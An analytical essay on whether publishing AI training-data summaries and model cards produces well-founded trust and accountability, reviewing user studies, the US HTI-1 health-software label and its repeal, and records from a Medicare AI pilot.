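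The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her BBC Reith Lectures of 2002 that people should aim to trust only those who deserve it, rather than to trust more. This requires institutions to be trustworthy and to give others evidence they can judge. O'Neill was also sceptical of transparency as a remedy, because publishing more information ends secrecy but doesn't stop deception, and too much information can make it harder to work out whom to believe. On this view, publishing a training-data summary helps the public only if people can use it to tell a good model from a bad one.

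Unlike trust, accountability doesn't depend on how users feel. Even if a hospital never showed its pharmacists the description of the dosing program, it could hold the developer accountable for any false statement in it.

### Happy faces, sad faces

In the most detailed experiment on training data and trust, *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, Chen and Sundar (2023) showed 430 people a website called Emotion Reader, which presented a fictitious system for recognising facial expressions in photographs. They told the participants that an algorithm had learned from nearly 10,000 faces, which volunteers had labelled as joyful, sad, angry and so on.

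Each participant then saw a sample of the labelled faces. About half the participants saw only correct labels, while the others saw a sample in which half the labels were wrong, with some smiling people labelled sad. The participants rated the credibility of the training data on a scale from 1 to 7. Next, one group saw that the system had classified two Black and two white faces correctly, a second saw that it had got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong, and a third saw no results. Everyone then answered questions about three kinds of trust: whether they thought the system competent (cognitive trust), whether they felt an emotional bond with it (affective trust), and whether they would act on its advice (behavioural trust).

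Good labels raised the credibility rating by 3.15 points. To estimate how much of this carried over into trust, Chen and Sundar multiplied two effects:

indirect effect on trust = (effect of good labels on credibility) × (effect of one point of credibility on trust)

Each extra point of credibility was associated with 0.63 more points of behavioural trust, so the indirect effect was about 3.15 × 0.63, or 2 points on the 7-point scale. The indirect effect was about 1.5 points for affective trust and 0.7 for cognitive trust. But behavioural trust was low, averaging 3.06 across the whole sample, which is below the middle of the scale.

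The paper's abstract states that credible data increased trust "but not when the system shows bias". The full results are less reassuring. These are the indirect effects for participants who had watched a video of somebody else labelling the data:

| Kind of trust | No results shown | Unbiased results | Biased results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 1.35 | 0.66 | 0.04 |
| Affective | 1.60 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
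| Behavioural | 2.32 | 1.78 | 1.39 |

Only the effect on cognitive trust disappeared. When people had just watched the system get both Black faces wrong, good labels no longer made them think it more competent, but still made them more willing to take its advice. Chen and Sundar suggest that participants may have treated the errors as a one-off, since they saw only four results, or may have given the training data more weight than the results. The pattern worries the researchers because it resembles automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine even when it makes obvious mistakes.

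A comparison of cognitive trust scores supports the second explanation. Participants who found the data highly credible and saw no results scored about 5.6, while those who found the data least credible scored about 4.6, even after seeing the system get all four faces right. Four faces are a small test, so it was reasonable to consider the data too, but participants gave more weight to a good-looking sample of labels than to the system's perfect record.

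Some other participants labelled a few faces themselves, or saw that they might be able to. Chen and Sundar had expected this to make the data seem more credible, but it made no significant difference.

The second half of the calculation is weaker than the first because Chen and Sundar randomly assigned people to good or bad labels but could not randomly assign how credible anyone found the data. Some people may be more trusting and rate both the data and the system highly. Getting half the labels wrong is also an extreme case, and they suggest testing whether people would still trust data with 90% accurate labels. Their method suits labels that anyone can check at a glance. It would not work as well for disputed labels such as "hate speech", and it doesn't apply to the mostly unlabelled text used to pretrain a language model.

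### Noticing who is missing

People can easily spot a mislabelled smile, but they have more trouble noticing that a dataset contains too few people of one race, which is closer to what auditors worry about in practice.

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, found that, with help, people could use information about a system's training data to judge how far to trust it. They rewrote Gebru and colleagues' datasheets as plain-language questions and answers for ordinary users. After interviewing 17 people about a first version, they tested an improved one on 27 others: nine experts in machine learning, eight people with some knowledge of it and ten beginners. Each participant read about four systems, used for bail decisions, facial expression recognition, student admissions and speech transcription. Two of the systems had balanced training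 data, and the other two had data with obvious problems, such as a demographic imbalance or a high error rate.

Participants trusted the systems with problematic data less and thought them less fair. They found the descriptions equally useful whether or not the data was problematic. Two-thirds named the demographic information as the most useful part, and 21 of the 27 said the descriptions helped them judge fairness at least to some extent.

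Anik and Bunt call the resulting trust calibrated. It moved in the right direction, but the study compared good data with bad data and had no condition without a description, so it can't show whether people with no information would have trusted these systems too much or too little. The participants also discussed what they had read in interviews lasting 40 to 60 minutes, which is far more attention than most users will give a summary.

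An earlier experiment by Chen and Sundar, presented as a poster in 2021, was less encouraging. Users could not tell racially balanced labelled data from imbalanced data, and they thought both versions were more biased than an interface that showed which facial features the system used. The results of the two studies may differ because of how the data was presented. Anik and Bunt gave people charts and figures for each group, whereas someone looking at a collection of faces has to do the counting. If so, opening a dataset to the public would not be enough for ordinary users to notice a skew, and someone would have to measure it first and tell them.

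Telling people that a dataset is diverse risks making them trust a biased system. In a 2022 doctoral thesis, Chen tested a short description that mentioned racial diversity among the people in the training data or among those who labelled it. Reading this description before using the system made people expect it to be fairer and more accurate, and they trusted it more. Chen and Sundar report that the expectation of fairness could keep trust higher even after people had seen the system produce biased results. Asking users whether they agreed with the system's decisions did not restore the trust lost through biased results.

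Researchers who study labels on AI-made pictures and text are asking something else, namely whether people believe the content.

### What beginners and specialists want to know

The machine learning experts in Anik and Bunt's first study worried that ordinary people would misunderstand the information or make unnecessary complaints. In the second study, none of the non-experts reported difficulty understanding it. Beginners responded much as experts did, and expertise had no significant effect on any questionnaire score.

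This is weak evidence that experts and the public agree, because both groups were so small. With nine experts and ten beginners, a study of this kind would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.4 standard deviations. With a difference that large, about 92% of beginners would trust a system more than the average expert did. The study could easily have missed a moderate disagreement. Some of the experts did say that they wanted more information about how the systems reached their decisions, which a description of the data doesn't provide.

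Participants' interest in such descriptions depended on the stakes. Most of them, 22 of 27, thought the descriptions less necessary for systems that make unimportant decisions, such as recommending posts on social media. They read most carefully about bail and university admissions. By contrast, California's AB 2013 requires the same twelve topics for every system it covers. Those topics don't include the demographic make-up of the data, the part that Anik and Bunt's participants valued most.

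But what readers find useful can be a poor guide to what developers should disclose. After the first study, Anik and Bunt removed the questions about who had created the dataset, who had paid for it and who maintained it, because participants had rated them less useful. A user deciding whether to believe an answer may not need to know who paid for the data, but a regulator investigating a conflict of interest does. If companies designed their summaries only around what users like to read, they might cut the facts needed for accountability first.

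Professional organisations also say they want transparency. In March 2025, the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospital groups and technology companies, collected more than 150 responses from its members. About 90% rated AI transparency as important, and support was particularly high for publishing models' limitations and risks and for testing for bias in real use. CHAI promotes responsible AI, so its members are not typical of the health sector, let alone the public. It is also easy to call transparency important, and the survey doesn't show how many respondents would read a description of the training data or choose a different product because of it.

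### The data or the appearance of openness

Anik and Bunt's results suggest that people respond to what the data contains, not just to the fact that it was disclosed. If disclosure alone had persuaded people, trust would have been about the same for good and bad data. The low credibility ratings for the mislabelled faces also suggest that the content matters.

But people can only respond to what a company shows them. Emotion Reader had no algorithm and no 10,000 photographs, and participants trusted it more because of a few well-labelled faces that the researchers had chosen. A real company could do the same. Suppose half of its labels are wrong. If an auditor picks 20 of them at random, the chance that all 20 are right is:

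0.5^20 ≈ 1 in a million

If the company picks the 20 examples, it can make sure that all of them are right, so the sample is worthless as evidence. The same examples would be strong evidence if an auditor had drawn them, but visitors to a website could not tell from the examples who had chosen them. Chen and Sundar did not test whether participants cared who had chosen the sample.

Some of the paper's advice could make this problem worse. It suggests that designers use interface features to "tout the credibility of the labeled data" instead of just advertising accuracy. It also notes that people might find data more credible if they knew that domain experts had labelled it, which would reward companies that hire experts for show. Chen and Sundar do warn of a "knee-jerk tendency to over-trust systems that provide disclosure" when users don't examine what the disclosure contains. They recommend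 letting users question the system, for example by inspecting and changing the criteria it uses.

Neither experiment included the equivalent of a placebo, which here would be a polished statement about openness with no facts about the data. Without one, we can't tell how much of the benefit of a real summary comes from reading it and how much from seeing that it exists.

### A trial with real summaries

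The EU's public summaries make a better experiment possible. The Swiss model Apertus has one of the best summaries, and its corpus is open. Researchers could randomly divide several thousand people into four groups and ask them all to answer questions with the model's help. The first group would see no summary, and the second would see the real one. The third would see a version made as vague as most large companies' summaries, and the fourth would see a well-designed page about the developer's commitment to openness, with no information about the data. Everyone would use the same model, so any difference between the groups would come from what they had read.

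The questions would cover some subjects and languages that are common in the corpus and others that are rare. A person who understood the summary should be more cautious about the rare ones. The researchers would record how often people accepted the model's answers and calculate:

selectivity = (share of right answers accepted) − (share of wrong answers accepted)

These invented results show why the average level of trust would be misleading:

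| Group | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No summary | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| Page about openness | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| Vague summary | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Real summary | 80% | 55% | 25 points |

With these figures, the empty page would produce the most trust. The real summary would lower trust, but it would be the only one that helped. If the real summary produced the same pattern as the empty page, people would be responding to the appearance of openness.

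The trial would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65% in the share of wrong answers accepted, if each person saw one wrong answer. It would need fewer if each person saw several. Researchers should also let some participants choose whether to open the summary, because it may not help people who can ignore it, even if it helps those who are made to read it.

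A separate test could measure accountability. The researchers would give journalists, authors and data-protection officers one of the summaries each and a task, such as finding out whether the developer had used a particular website or whom to ask about removing personal information. Since the corpus is open, the researchers would know the right answers. The novelist might learn enough from the company's summary to make a complaint, even if reading it didn't increase her trust in the company.

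### A label for hospital software

Clinicians have stronger reasons than most users to care what a model learned from, since a model trained on adults may be wrong about a child. The United States has tried requiring developers to tell them. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal agency that certifies the software hospitals use for patient records, published the requirement in a rule known as HTI-1 (ONC, 2024). According to Healthcare Finance News' *HHS finalizes interoperability, algorithm transparency final rule*, more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified software, so the rule reached most of the health system.

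Since January 2025, certified software that includes a predictive tool, such as one that warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it learned from, how well it performs and how the developer will monitor it. Officials call this disclosure a model card and compare it to a nutrition label.

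The requirement is about to end. ONC proposed dropping it in December 2025, less than a year after it took effect, and confirmed the decision on 26 October 2026 in *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a rule known as HTI-5. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, the US government's audit office. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that developers will no longer have to display the information, keep it up to date or follow the risk-management rules that came with it. The $1.55 billion is the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule, which also removes 14 other certification requirements that are unrelated or only loosely related to this one.

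### Did anybody read it?

ONC argued mainly that clinicians did not use the label. It said in its proposal that most lack the time or technical background, and that no public evidence showed that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened, recorded or changed any of the information. It also argued that the expected savings had not appeared, that the rule did not apply to other technology companies working in health care, and that removing the rule would encourage innovation.

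The California Department of Justice (2026) disputed this in a letter to the agency. It had been investigating hospitals' use of algorithms since August 2022, and providers had told it they needed clear and complete information from software companies. Many hospitals said they relied on the seller's own assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and generally knew little about how the seller had built it. Some had removed race from their data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The department argued that if clinicians find the labels hard to use, the government should improve them.

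The lack of public evidence that anyone read the labels is weak evidence that nobody did. Software can count how often people open a page, and ONC could have asked developers for those figures before deciding. California's evidence shows that hospitals want information, but not that clinicians who have it rely more on good tools and less on bad ones. Neither side has much evidence on this point, and the experiments with Emotion Reader and the bail program can't supply it. A doctor on a night shift has a patient to treat, some knowledge of medicine to compare with the program's advice, and much less time than Anik and Bunt's participants had. A study of doctors and nurses would be better evidence than the responses of nine machine learning experts.

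Nonalgorithmic accepts that few clinicians read the label at the bedside but argues that they were never its main readers. A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the label, and some pointed out that the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety were the ones who needed it. Such a team can read the label before a tool goes into use and later compare the seller's promises with how the tool performed. If the team rejects a tool, clinicians are safer without having read the label, a benefit that counting how many doctors opened it would miss.

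Even a committee would need the right information. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that many American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care. As the California Department of Justice explains, the program used the cost of patients' past care to measure how ill they were. Black patients often had less access to care, so their care cost less than that of equally ill white patients, and the program underestimated their needs. A label that reported only the patients' ages and races might have looked satisfactory. A reader would have needed to know that the program predicted costs, and why cost was a poor measure of illness.

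Some clinical and buying decisions will still involve a label. CHAI has introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems, and any hospital can demand the same 31 items in its contracts. Large hospital groups can probably insist on them more easily than small ones. Many predictive tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review of medical devices. For those, Nonalgorithmic says, the only remaining federal protection will be a rule against discrimination.

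### Records that nobody needed to trust

A test of AI in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, is an example of accountability without much trust. Medicare is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The companies that supply the AI earn part of their pay from the savings when requests are denied. The Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained records of the test through a lawsuit and released some in October 2026.

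According to Nonalgorithmic, the records show that in the first three months Medicare's managers sent compliance demands to four of the six suppliers without telling the public. The demands concerned problems such as late decisions and apparently wrong denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the share to 84%. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not.

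These records concern results, not training data, and they probably made people trust the system less. They were valuable because they documented what the AI decided and what the reviewers changed, which a court case could reveal. They also show why a label should include the question about funding, even though Anik and Bunt's participants rated it less useful. The answer could tell a patient that a supplier profits when her treatment is refused.

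After the federal requirement ends, some hospitals will have labels and others won't, but comparing them would be misleading because hospitals that insist on a label are probably more careful in other ways. A large hospital group could run a fairer test. It would collect the 31 items for every tool it was considering and give them to a randomly chosen half of its buying committees, while the other half used the sellers' ordinary brochures. Independent testers would measure how well each tool performed on the hospitals' own patients. If the committees with labels rejected more of the bad tools without rejecting more of the good ones, the test would show that labels improve buying decisions, even if doctors never read them.
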